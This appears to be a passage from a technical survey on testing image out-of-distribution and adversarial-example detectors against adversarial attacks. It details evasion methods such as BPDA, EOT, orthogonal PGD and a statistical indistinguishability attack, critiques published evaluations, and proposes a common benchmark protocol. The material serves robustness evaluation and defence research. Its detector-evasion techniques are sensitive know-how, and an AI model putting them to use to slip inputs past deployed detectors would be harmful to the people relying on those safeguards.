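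AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on five of the six datasets, and on VisA it lowered AUROC by only 0.3 points. The exception, Fashion-MNIST, is doubtful because the summary's entries for AutoAttack and A3 may be swapped. The summary lists 87.4% for AutoAttack, but that is the average of the per-class results for A3. The A3 figures for ImageNet also disagree, with 61.8% in the summary and 54.7% in the per-class results.

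A3 gives the lowest AUROC on four datasets and CAA gives the lowest on ImageNet, so no attack is the strongest on every dataset. An evaluation with only AutoAttack would have overestimated COBRA's AUROC by five points on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet, compared with the lowest value in the table for each dataset.

One result in the paper cannot be a worst case. For pictures of carpet, one of the 15 categories in MVTecAD, AUROC was 60.7% without an attack and 84.9% under PGD. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the attack made the anomalies easier to detect. If the evaluation had kept the most damaging score for each image, including the score without an attack, AUROC under attack could not have exceeded 60.7%.

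### Different tests under the same name

For a detector, "evaluated with AutoAttack" can refer to at least three procedures. The RODEO study attacks the detection score using AutoAttack without its DLR part, and the COBRA study replaces that part with PGD. *TriScore* uses AutoAttack to fool the classifier and then checks whether the detector flags the resulting images, so it does not attack the detection score.

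Even for classifiers, "AutoAttack" does not always mean the standard attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB because it had little effect on the classifiers tested, and attacks only a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are only about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. RobustBench provides the standard figure for this comparison, but there is no such reference for detectors.

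The COBRA paper uses two attack names for the same results. Its main text refers readers to an appendix for other detectors' performance under AutoAttack. That appendix has "A3" in its heading but "AutoAttack" in its table caption.

Results from a plainly described PGD attack can be easier to compare than results from an adapted AutoAttack. For novelty detection on CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack results of 69.3% for RODEO and 65.9% for COBRA are close but not directly comparable, because the radius was 8/255 for RODEO and 4/255 for COBRA, and the attacks differed. Mirzaei and colleagues also tested COBRA with 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, where its AUROC was 47.4%, compared with 70.2% for RODEO. Part of this 23-point gap reflects training, since RODEO trained at 8/255 with help from pretrained models, while COBRA trained at 4/255 without them.

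## Attacks designed for a particular detector

Standard classifier attacks, AutoAttack and stored images are all limited because their designers chose them before seeing the detector under test. An attacker who has the detector can study it first and look for inputs it handles badly. A detector may do well on a fixed set of attacks only because none of them uses such inputs.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, making full use of that knowledge and restricted only by the threat model. The paper compares this to the final evaluation of a model on test data. If the designer changes the defence afterwards, the changed version needs a new attack.

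### How earlier defences failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten recent methods for detecting adversarial images. They concluded that such images are much harder to detect than researchers had thought, and that the properties thought to distinguish them are not intrinsic to them. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

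A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but images that fool the model still exist. The classifier by Xiao and colleagues is a later example, and Square Attack did better on it than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Each of the classifier's layers keeps only the largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can switch many units on or off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the score a step away.

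Designers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each substantially below the published figure. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

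Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. But no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If they are right, a benchmark cannot replace attacks designed for each detector with a longer list of standard attacks.

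### The main tools

A detector may alter the image, run the network several times and combine several scores. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking all these steps together whenever gradients can pass through the whole defence. They also recommend a consistent objective, meaning that a higher value always indicates a more successful attack. Many of the tests they examined used an objective that might not have produced a successful attack even if maximised exactly.

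One recommended attack on detectors is feature matching. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and perturbs the input until its features at some inner layer match that image's features. Any score that depends only on these features is then the same for both.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose a detector rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and multiplies the result by 3. A value of 0.37 becomes 0.25, and a very small increase doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero. BPDA runs the real detector forwards, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged. The gradient is then 3, so the attacker increases the pixel value to raise the score. At 0.38 the rounded value jumps to 0.5 and the score rises by 0.75.

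Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for detectors with random components. A single gradient reflects one random draw $r$, so the attacker averages over $n$ of them:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[S_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_{r_i}(x)$$

The typical error of this average falls with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

A joint attack also has to balance two objectives. The usual method is a weighted sum of the classification loss $J$ and the detection score $S$:

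$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; J(x+\delta, y) + \lambda\, S(x+\delta)$$

With a small $\lambda$, the attacker mostly fools the classifier. With a large one, the attacker mostly keeps the detector silent.

Orthogonal PGD, which Bryniarski and colleagues proposed in 2021, works on one objective at a time. While the classifier is still right, the attacker raises its loss, and afterwards raises the detection score. Before each step, the attacker removes the part of the gradient that would affect the other objective. If $g_J$ and $g_S$ are the two gradients, a step against the classifier follows

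$$g_J - \frac{g_J \cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|^2}\, g_S$$

For a two-pixel image with $g_J = (4, 1)$ and $g_S = (-1, 1)$, following $g_J$ directly would lower the detection score and might trigger an alarm. The formula instead gives $(2.5, 2.5)$, which still raises the loss but leaves the detection score unchanged to first order.

### The statistical indistinguishability attack

In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) tried to build one adaptive attack that works on many detectors without changes. Many detectors rely on the assumption that attacked images have statistically different features from natural ones, so the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) perturbs a whole batch of images until this difference disappears.

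To measure the difference between two sets of images $A$ and $B$, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity $k$, which is 1 for images with identical features and close to 0 for images with very different ones. In its squared form, it is

$$\text{MMD}^2(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\,[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(a,b)]$$

If images are as similar across the two sets as within them, the terms cancel and the result is zero. SIA minimises

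$$\gamma \sum_{i} \text{MMD}_i(X_g,\, X_0+\Delta) \;+\; \sum_{j} L(x_j+\delta_j,\, t_j)$$

Here $X_g$ is a guide set of natural images, $X_0+\Delta$ is the batch of perturbed images, and $i$ runs over the layers of the network. The loss $L$ is high until the classifier assigns image $j$ to the wrong class $t_j$ the attacker chose. Kaya and colleagues minimised this objective with 200 PGD steps at a radius of 0.03, or about 8/255, on batches of 250 images.

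The sum over layers was necessary. When the attack matched only the features just before the logits, the detector on those features failed, but detectors on most earlier layers still recognised between 80% and 100% of the test sets, each made up of 100 attacked images. When the attack matched the features at all layers, no layer's detector recognised more than 3% of the sets, and 97% of the attacked images still fooled the classifier.

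The weight $\gamma$ controls the same trade-off as $\lambda$. The following results are for SAMMD, a detector that examines sets of images, here 300 per set.

| γ | Images that fool the classifier | Sets that SAMMD detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

SIA reduced five published detectors of adversarial images to near chance. Their designers had run adaptive attacks on three of them and claimed that those three were secure. Kaya and colleagues also used SIA to perturb OOD images, which a leading OOD detector (Sun et al., 2021) could then no longer distinguish from ID inputs. An OOD image has no correct class to move away from, so making its features resemble those of ID images can be enough to evade the detector.

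An attack like this could be part of a standard test, since a detector that fails it is weak whatever its design. Passing would prove less, because SIA matches the features of the image itself, and a detector can also use other information, such as how adding noise to the image changes the score.

### ROSS and the attack on its unsmoothed score

ROSS, the post-hoc detector that Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio present in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (May 2026), uses exactly this information. It makes 25 copies of an image with different Gaussian noise and computes an existing score for each. It then takes the median $m$ of the 25 scores and their median absolute deviation $d$, a measure of how much they vary. With $q$ for the value that 95% of ID images exceed, the new score is

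$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(m, q) + \max(0,\, m-q)\,\Big(1 + \frac{0.05}{d}\Big)$$

An image gets a bonus if its scores are stable and their median is above $q$, because scores are assumed to vary more around OOD images than around ID images.

The main tests use 40-step PGD in two directions. One attack changes only ID images, to lower their scores, and the other changes only OOD images, to raise theirs. Both follow the gradient of the existing score without smoothing. The following AUROC values are averages over six OOD datasets at a radius of 4/255, on OpenOOD's ordinary networks. GEN measures how concentrated the class probabilities are, and fDBD estimates how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes.

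| Detector | CIFAR-10, ID lowered | CIFAR-10, OOD raised | CIFAR-100, ID lowered | CIFAR-100, OOD raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.73% | 25.06% | 32.40% | 21.83% |
| ODIN | 50.43% | 25.85% | 27.76% | 31.36% |
| GEN | 52.36% | 24.07% | 23.24% | 23.29% |
| PRO with GEN | 71.85% | 41.28% | 24.03% | 22.78% |
| ROSS with GEN | 71.95% | 71.62% | 56.66% | 57.69% |
| fDBD | 58.89% | 43.52% | 32.94% | 30.40% |
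| PRO with fDBD | 72.38% | 47.59% | 38.82% | 28.38% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.34% | 74.58% | 57.13% | 58.48% |

ROSS is far ahead in most columns, but the comparison favours it. The attack on GEN targets the score GEN uses to make its decision, while the attack on ROSS targets a substitute that contains neither the median nor the bonus.

In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues also attack ROSS itself, using EOT with five noisy copies at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. This attack was weaker than the one on the unsmoothed score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. They attribute this to EOT giving only a noisy estimate of the gradient, while the unsmoothed score gives a precise one. They cite Gao and colleagues, who found that EOT helps only when a defence adds much more noise than ROSS does. They also state that ROSS does not mask gradients.

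The result conflicts with a standard sanity test. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) applies a version, which it credits to Carlini and colleagues, in which a many-step attack should do more damage than a single-step one, and a white-box attack more than a black-box one. An attacker who knows all of ROSS can still run the simpler attack and keep its images, so the best attack on ROSS must be at least as strong as the simpler one. The EOT attack evidently failed to find some of the images with which the simpler attack fooled ROSS.

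Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) against applying their checklist without thinking about the particular defence, so the explanation should be checked against this one. The EOT gradient was plausibly too noisy, because the median of five scores is the score of a single copy. Its gradient comes from that copy alone, and a different copy may be the median at the next step. But the remedy for a noisy average is a larger sample, such as the 20 gradients per step that AutoAttack uses for random classifiers.

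The explanation also doesn't show that the unsmoothed gradient is the best one available. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25/255, six times the attack radius, and the score may slope differently at the noisy copies than at the image itself. An attacker could also target the bonus. Suppose that $q$ is 0.6 and an attacker has raised an OOD image's median to 0.9. With $d = 0.1$, ROSS gives a score of 1.05. If the attacker finds a flat region where $d = 0.001$, the score is 15.9. An attack that optimizes the unsmoothed score doesn't search for such regions.

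The appendix reports how ROSS with GEN performs on CIFAR-10 as the amount of noise changes. The attacks again target the unsmoothed score, here with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Noise | AUROC, no attack | ID lowered | OOD raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 44.82% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 54.90% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 56.85% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 55.80% | 50.46% |

Stoica and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. The same numbers could arise because the unsmoothed gradient becomes a worse guide for the attack as the noise increases. An EOT attack with many more samples, started from the images that the simpler attack found, could distinguish between the two explanations. Stoica and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, which did not reliably lower ROSS's performance within 8/255. This result adds little evidence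 of robustness, because random variation in the score can hide the effect of the small changes that such an attack tests.

### PRO and ODIN

PRO and ODIN both perturb each image themselves before scoring it, but in opposite directions. ODIN raises the classifier's confidence. PRO, by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, takes a few gradient steps that lower the score and keeps the lowest value it finds:

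$$S_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \min\{S(x_0), S(x_1), \dots, S(x_K)\}$$

PRO's perturbations usually lower a network's confidence more on OOD images than on ID images, which widens the gap between them. PRO works especially well with networks trained to resist perturbations, because they stay confident on ID images. On CIFAR-10, PRO raised GEN's average AUROC on unattacked images from 90.30% to 91.79% with an ordinary network and from 92.14% to 95.00% with a robust one.

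PRO defends better against attacks that lower ID scores than against attacks that raise OOD scores. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, PRO with fDBD nearly matches ROSS when the attacker lowers ID scores, but is 27 points behind when the attacker raises OOD scores. This is probably because an attacked ID image already has a low score, so PRO's own steps lower it little further, while they still lower the scores of the unattacked OOD images. On CIFAR-100, adding PRO to fDBD lowers AUROC by two points when the attacker raises OOD scores.

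Stoica and colleagues expect the opposite pattern for ODIN, and their CIFAR-100 results agree, at 27.76% when the attacker lowers ID scores and 31.36% when the attacker raises OOD scores. In their text, they swap these two figures and so describe ODIN as weaker against score-raising attacks, which contradicts their own explanation. On CIFAR-10, however, ODIN is much weaker against score-raising attacks, and its results are within two points of MSP's in both directions. Only the CIFAR-100 results, then, support the claim that ODIN's perturbation protects it against score-raising attacks.

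PRO and ODIN may have benefited from the same indirect attack as ROSS. According to the description of the tests, the gradients came from the base score, which would mean that the attacker ignored the perturbation each detector adds.

### TriScore and the choice of λ

*TriScore*, by Gursoy and Mansard (October 2026), combines three signals from an ordinary classifier:

- a variant of the energy score;
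- an estimate of how close the features are to a class boundary;
- the change in the class probabilities when someone flips or crops the image.

*TriScore* gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the image. The main tests use ten attacks that target only the classifier. In these tests, *TriScore* has the highest mean AUROC of 16 detectors on all four networks, between 62% and 72%.

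In an appendix, Gursoy and Mansard add a joint attack with full knowledge of the detector. The boundary estimate contains a gradient, so differentiating it exactly would require second derivatives. They avoid this with a form of BPDA that recomputes the gradient at every step but treats it as a constant during differentiation. They scale the classifier's and the detector's gradients to the same length before adding them, so that $\lambda$ does not depend on the units of the score. The attack takes 40 PGD steps at 4/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images per network.

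The table gives the joint success rate when the detector flags 5% of clean ID images. The last column shows each classifier's ordinary error rate, calculated from the number of images it got right before the attack.

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Classification errors, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
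| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 19.0% |

At $\lambda = 0$, the attacker ignores the detector, which catches many of the images on three of the networks. At $\lambda = 4$, joint success is almost the same as the ordinary error rate. The attacker evades the detector but seems to change hardly any predictions, so the successes are mostly images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

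The sharp drop between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$ occurs because PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient for each pixel value. Suppose the classifier's gradient for one value is 0.3 and the detector's is −0.2. The combined gradient is positive for $\lambda = 1$ and negative for $\lambda = 2$, so the pixel value moves a full step in the opposite direction. Once the detector's gradient determines most of the signs, the attack has little effect on the classifier.

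A tester who tried only $\lambda = 4$ would have reported a joint success rate of at most 24%, and *TriScore* would have looked strong on every network. The choice of $\lambda$ can also reverse a ranking, since Swin-T looks like the safest network at $\lambda = 0$ and the least safe at $\lambda = 0.5$. Values of $\lambda$ are comparable between papers only if both papers scale their gradients in the same way.

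The rise from 16.3% to 99.3% on Swin-T probably overstates how much an attacker gains from knowing the detector. When Gursoy and Mansard pooled the images from their ten ordinary attacks, which were not designed to evade *TriScore*, it flagged only 6.8% of them on Swin-T and at most 13.2% on any network, at the same false alarm rate. The attack at $\lambda = 0$ was evidently much easier to detect than most of those ten, perhaps because it pushed the features far past the class boundary.

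Gursoy and Mansard state that *TriScore* is not robust to an attacker who knows the detector, and they limit their claim to attacks on the classifier. They also tested five other detectors, including MSP and the energy score, on the images made to fool *TriScore*, and at least 99% of the images evaded these detectors too. These figures may understate *TriScore*'s weakness, because the attack used no restarts and a real attacker could also try every $\lambda$ on each image and keep whichever worked.

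### A detector with a fuller adaptive test

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports its adaptive tests in more detail. Its detector looks for adversarial images, not OOD images. It relies on the observation that an adversarial perturbation often grows sharply at a few layers of the network. Small additional networks reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and the detector treats a large error as a sign of an attack. A second score measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed.

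Yun and colleagues attacked the combined score with PGD and used BPDA for the steps that block gradients. They tried three values of $\lambda$, reported ten false alarm rates and repeated everything five times. The joint success rates below are 100% minus the published robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and cover only images the classifier got right before the attack.

| λ | 5% false alarms | 25% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
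|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 45.7% | 25.2% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 48.8% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 55.5% | 31.5% |

This format lets readers pick the false alarm rate that matters to them. In their text, Yun and colleagues compare their detector with two earlier ones at a false alarm rate of 25%, where theirs does clearly better. Few applications could reject a quarter of all normal images, though, and at a rate of 5%, more than three quarters of the attacks succeed.

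The sweep may also miss the strongest setting, because the attack does the most damage at $\lambda = 1$, the largest value tested. The differences across the sweep are within the variation between runs at 5% false alarms, but they are clearer at 50%. *TriScore*'s sweep is more informative about where the attack peaks, because success rises and then falls within the tested range.

Yun and colleagues also ran orthogonal PGD, which succeeded on 66.3% of the images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The weighted sum succeeded more often, so a tester who relied on orthogonal PGD alone would have overestimated the detector's robustness. The two objectives conflicted on 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, where the direction that fools the classifier pointed partly against the one that reduces the reconstruction warning.

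A further test used SimBA, a gradient-free attack that makes 1,000 queries to the classifier. The system withstood it on 97.62% of the images. Yun and colleagues describe this as a check for gradient masking, but the test cannot reveal masking in the detector because SimBA used only the classifier's output and was not set up to evade the detector. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the detector has considerable difficulty at low false alarm rates and that stronger attacks with restarts have not yet been tried.

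### Whether detection is easier than classification

Detection is in principle not much easier than making classifiers robust, although many researchers turned to it because it seemed easier. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust at a radius $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier similarly robust at $\varepsilon/2$.

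The construction combines the detector with its classifier. Suppose that an attacker has moved an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, giving $x'$. To classify $x'$, the defender does the following:

1. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original $x$ is in this region and the detector accepts clean images.
2. Give $x'$ the class that the original classifier assigns to the accepted image.

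The accepted image is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ away from $x$. The detector is robust at that radius, so any image it accepts within that distance is classified correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof gives a way to check published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

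For example, if the SimBA result of 97.62% were the true worst case at 8/255, the construction would correctly classify more than 90% of these images at 4/255, even after subtracting the 5% false alarms. That would be very surprising, because the underlying classifier had only ordinary training. The PGD attack on the same system confirms that the true figure is far lower.

Tramèr's result applies to joint attacks on ID images, including those on *TriScore*. It does not extend to OOD images that an attacker tries to pass off as ID, because the proof requires the original image to have a correct class and an OOD image has none. ProoD is evidence that the two problems differ, because it gives guarantees for perturbed OOD images even though its classifier is not itself robust. Readers can therefore compare a claim that joint attacks rarely succeed at 8/255 with the best robust classifiers at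 4/255, but they have no such check for the AUROC of ROSS or ATD under attack.

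## What a common test protocol would have to specify

Under a common protocol, two groups that test the same detector should get nearly the same figures, and a third group should be able to correct those figures with a stronger attack. The tests in *HALO* come closest so far. They use OpenOOD's ID and OOD datasets and its training outliers, and they attack ID images alone, OOD images alone, and both together, with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. But this is one paper's set-up, and it has no procedure for later corrections.

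A full protocol has to specify many details, from the attacker's goal to how to correct old results. Published advice covers some of them, mainly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist by Carlini and colleagues. That checklist mostly addresses classifiers, so testers have to infer the rest from how earlier tests of detectors went wrong.

### The attacker's goal, radius and knowledge

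Each entry needs separate results for attacks that raise the scores of OOD images and attacks that lower the scores of ID images, because a detector can do much worse against one than the other. *HALO* reports that, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, ATOM's AUROC was 49.76% when the attacker changed the OOD images but 3.33% when the attacker changed the ID images. The tester can use the same attacked images to compute the result for attacks on both ID and OOD images, without running another attack.

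The joint attack needs its own ranking, though this is an inference. A separate ranking would also partly ease the dispute over perturbed ID images. A detector that flags such images does worse in the ID-side results and better against joint attacks, and readers can use the ranking that fits their purpose.

For the norm and radius, the obvious starting point is RobustBench's maximum-norm limits of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the radius, so CIFAR entries should also include results at smaller radii. The values suggested here, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, are inferred from the ALOE tests, where weak detectors were indistinguishable at 3/255. Carlini and colleagues also say that an attack refutes a defence only within the threat model stated by the defence's designers. A detector designed for 1/255 would still be tested at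 8/255, but a low score there would not refute its designers' claim.

The attacker should know everything about the detector except random numbers drawn separately for each input. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs. A fixed random vector added to the network's output would fail the second condition, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

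Tests with a less informed attacker can badly overstate robustness. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) attacked ATOM for 20,000 steps without gradients. With SVHN as OOD data and a radius of 0.01, AUROC fell only from 99.6% to 99.2%. Meinke and colleagues' white-box attacks had reduced it to 8.6% on the same datasets at the same radius.

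The protocol still needs a budget of gradients and queries, so that everyone runs the same attacks. The budget should not exclude stronger attacks later because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

### Data, networks and pixels

OpenOOD already fixes the datasets, the validation images and the permitted training outliers. A protocol should refer to the lists of image files in OpenOOD's code repository, not just to dataset names. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that show CIFAR-10 classes, while *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts 1,207 such images in the same test set.

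The permitted outliers share no classes with the test data, but they come from ImageNet, as Tiny ImageNet does, and comparing class lists doesn't reveal this shared source. In *HALO*'s tests without an attack, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.97% on Tiny ImageNet and 90.63% on CIFAR-100, although OpenOOD counts both as near-OOD. The network may have learned to recognise the source of the images as well as their unfamiliar content. Methods that train on these outliers therefore need a separate result for each dataset.

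Post-hoc detectors should all use the same networks. OpenOOD's three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks could be used for one ranking, and three adversarially trained networks for another. Defences such as ATD that come with their own networks should have a third ranking. Splitting the rankings is an inference, but Carlini and colleagues do ask designers to release the network they tested, along with a short script that runs the whole defence. In one set of retests they mention, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

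The protocol should scale pixel values to 0–1 and apply the attack radius before the network normalises the image. OpenOOD's evaluator takes the preprocessing as a separate input, so an attack must include it when computing gradients. The attack must also clip pixel values to the valid range after each step. Most of an MNIST digit image is pure black, and without clipping an attack could push those pixels below 0, which no image file can store. For CIFAR, the attack should change the image at 32 × 32 pixels, because Fort's results depended heavily on whether he enlarged the image before attacking it. These pixel rules are inferences from earlier discrepancies.

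### Common, adaptive and randomised attacks

The parts of AutoAttack that work on a detector suggest a common set of four attacks:

1. APGD on the detection score, with 100 steps from each of ten random starts.
2. APGD on a second function that ranks images in nearly the same order, with the same number of steps.
3. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.
4. Images that have already fooled other detectors, within the same radius.

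The combination is an inference, but the number of random starts follows Carlini and colleagues, who report that using at least ten has proved effective. They expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and suggest doubling the number of steps to check. They also advise against filling a test with nearly identical attacks such as PGD and BIM, which differ only in the random start.

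Every entry also needs an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation fundamentally flawed if it lacks one, because researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences. The designers should write the first adaptive attack because they know the detector best. They also have the least interest in its success, so someone outside the group should write a second. This division of labour is an inference. Outsiders may be hard to find, since in 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper retesting defences for every ten proposing them.

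On each image, the designers' attack must do at least as much damage as the common set of attacks. Where it doesn't, as with the attack on ROSS's full score, the common attack's result counts. For joint attacks, the designers should try a range of weights $\lambda$, because *TriScore* would have looked safe if tested only at one badly chosen value.

For randomised detectors, the attack should average gradients over many random draws. Twenty draws per step, as in AutoAttack, is a reasonable start, and doubling the number shows whether it is enough. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking a version of the detector with its random numbers fixed. If the attack fails on that version too, the attack is probably faulty.

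When scores are random, keeping the most damaging result for each image also makes the attack look stronger than it is, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The tester can avoid this by using one set of random draws to choose the image and another to score it. This rule is an inference.

### Thresholds, metrics and corrections

The threshold should come from clean ID validation images, since a developer has to set it before any attack. OpenOOD holds out 1,000 of them for CIFAR-10. With a target of 5% false alarms, the standard error of the actual rate is

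$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.7\%$$

Each entry should also report the false alarm rate on the in-distribution test images. The validation set comes from Zhang and colleagues and is presumably used to set the threshold.

At that threshold, an entry should give the share of attacked OOD images accepted, the share of attacked ID images rejected and the joint success rate. It should also give AUROC and classification accuracy, with and without an attack. Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy and, when a defence can reject inputs, a curve showing how that accuracy changes with the threshold. The other metrics are inferred from the three goals. Testers should also publish the raw scores, so that others can recompute FPR95 with either positive class or AUROC with a different rule for ties.

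Averages over datasets can mislead under attack too. In *HALO*'s tests with both in-distribution and OOD inputs attacked, ATD averaged 54.5% on the four far-OOD datasets and TRADES 45.7%. Without MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which ATD scored 95.46%, the order reverses, with ATD averaging 40.8% and TRADES 49.7%.

When someone finds a stronger attack, its result should replace the old one. Carlini and colleagues say that if later work reduces a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the original figure is wrong and future papers should cite 80%. For detectors, the maintainer can make this correction image by image. Outsiders submit perturbed images, the maintainer checks that they are within the allowed radius and pixel range, and each image's new score replaces the recorded one if it is more damaging. AUROC under attack can then only stay the same or fall. If the designers later change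 the detector, it becomes a new entry and needs a new adaptive attack.

### Sanity checks on the attack

Some results can show that an attack is faulty before anyone finds a better one. The following checks adapt those of Carlini and colleagues to detectors.

| Change to the attack | Expected effect on attacked AUROC |
|---|---|
| Larger radius | Falls or stays the same |
| More steps | Falls or stays the same, then levels off |
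| White-box instead of black-box | Falls or stays the same, on almost every image as well as on average |
| No limit on the perturbation | Falls to about 0% |

In the last check, the attacker can turn every OOD image into the highest-scoring ID image, so if AUROC stays well above zero, the attack's search is inadequate. The result does not measure the detector's robustness, because the altered images really are ID.

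A limited version of the check is possible at a radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image with pixel values from 0 to 1 uniformly grey. If the attacker does this to both ID and OOD images, the detector cannot tell them apart, so the worst-case AUROC when both are attacked is at most 50%.

ALOE's published results fail the first check because its AUROC was higher at 4/255 than at 3/255. If both results came from the same network, the tester could have fixed this by reusing the images found at the smaller radius. The third check is not very informative for randomised detectors, because current black-box attacks perform badly against them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their list.

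### A worked entry for the energy score on CIFAR-10

The energy score is a convenient example because it has no random parts and its gradient is easy to compute. It also has a natural second function to attack. With ten classes, the score always lies between the highest logit and that logit plus $\log 10 \approx 2.3$:

$$\max_i z_i(x) \;\le\; S_{\text{energy}}(x) \;\le\; \max_i z_i(x) + \log 10$$

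An attacker can therefore raise an OOD image's score by raising one class's logit, trying each of the ten classes in turn. To lower an ID image's score, the attacker lowers whichever logit is highest, from ten random starts. In both cases, the second attack takes 10 × 100 steps, as many as the first.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and side | OOD scores raised; ID scores lowered; both; joint attack ranked separately |
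| Norm and radii | Maximum norm; 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 |
| Knowledge and budget | Full knowledge; 2,000 gradients per image; 5,000 queries for Square Attack |
| Data and networks | OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test and its three ResNet-18 networks; no training outliers |
| Pixels | 32 × 32, from 0 to 1, clipped; radius applied before normalisation |
| Common attacks | APGD on the energy score and on single logits; Square Attack; images from other detectors |
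| Adaptive attack | For the detector alone, the two APGD attacks; for the joint attack, six values of λ |
| Randomness | None |
| Threshold | Accepts 95% of the 1,000 clean ID validation images |
| AUROC without an attack | 87.58% near-OOD, 91.21% far-OOD |
| Results under attack | To be measured |
| Corrections | Most damaging valid score for each image |

The computation required depends on the number of test images. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many they use for MNIST, so the count here is an assumption. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023), which follows OpenOOD's set-up, uses the 10,000 MNIST test images.

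| Dataset | Images | Gradient evaluations at one radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 9,000 | 18.0 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 20.0 million |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7,797 | 15.6 million |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 20.0 million |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 52.1 million |
| Textures | 5,640 | 11.3 million |
| Places365 | 35,195 | 70.4 million |
| Total | 103,664 | 207.3 million |

With all 70,000 MNIST digits, the total would be 327 million. Six joint attacks of 100 steps on the ID images would add only 5.4 million.

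Yoon and colleagues' MSP-based classifiers took 1.8 seconds to process 10,000 images on a V100, an older data-centre chip. At that speed, if a gradient takes three times as long as an ordinary pass, 207 million gradients would take about 31 hours. Testing three networks at each of four radii would take roughly 15 days on one V100. A single 40-step PGD run, as in *HALO*, would need a fiftieth of the gradients.

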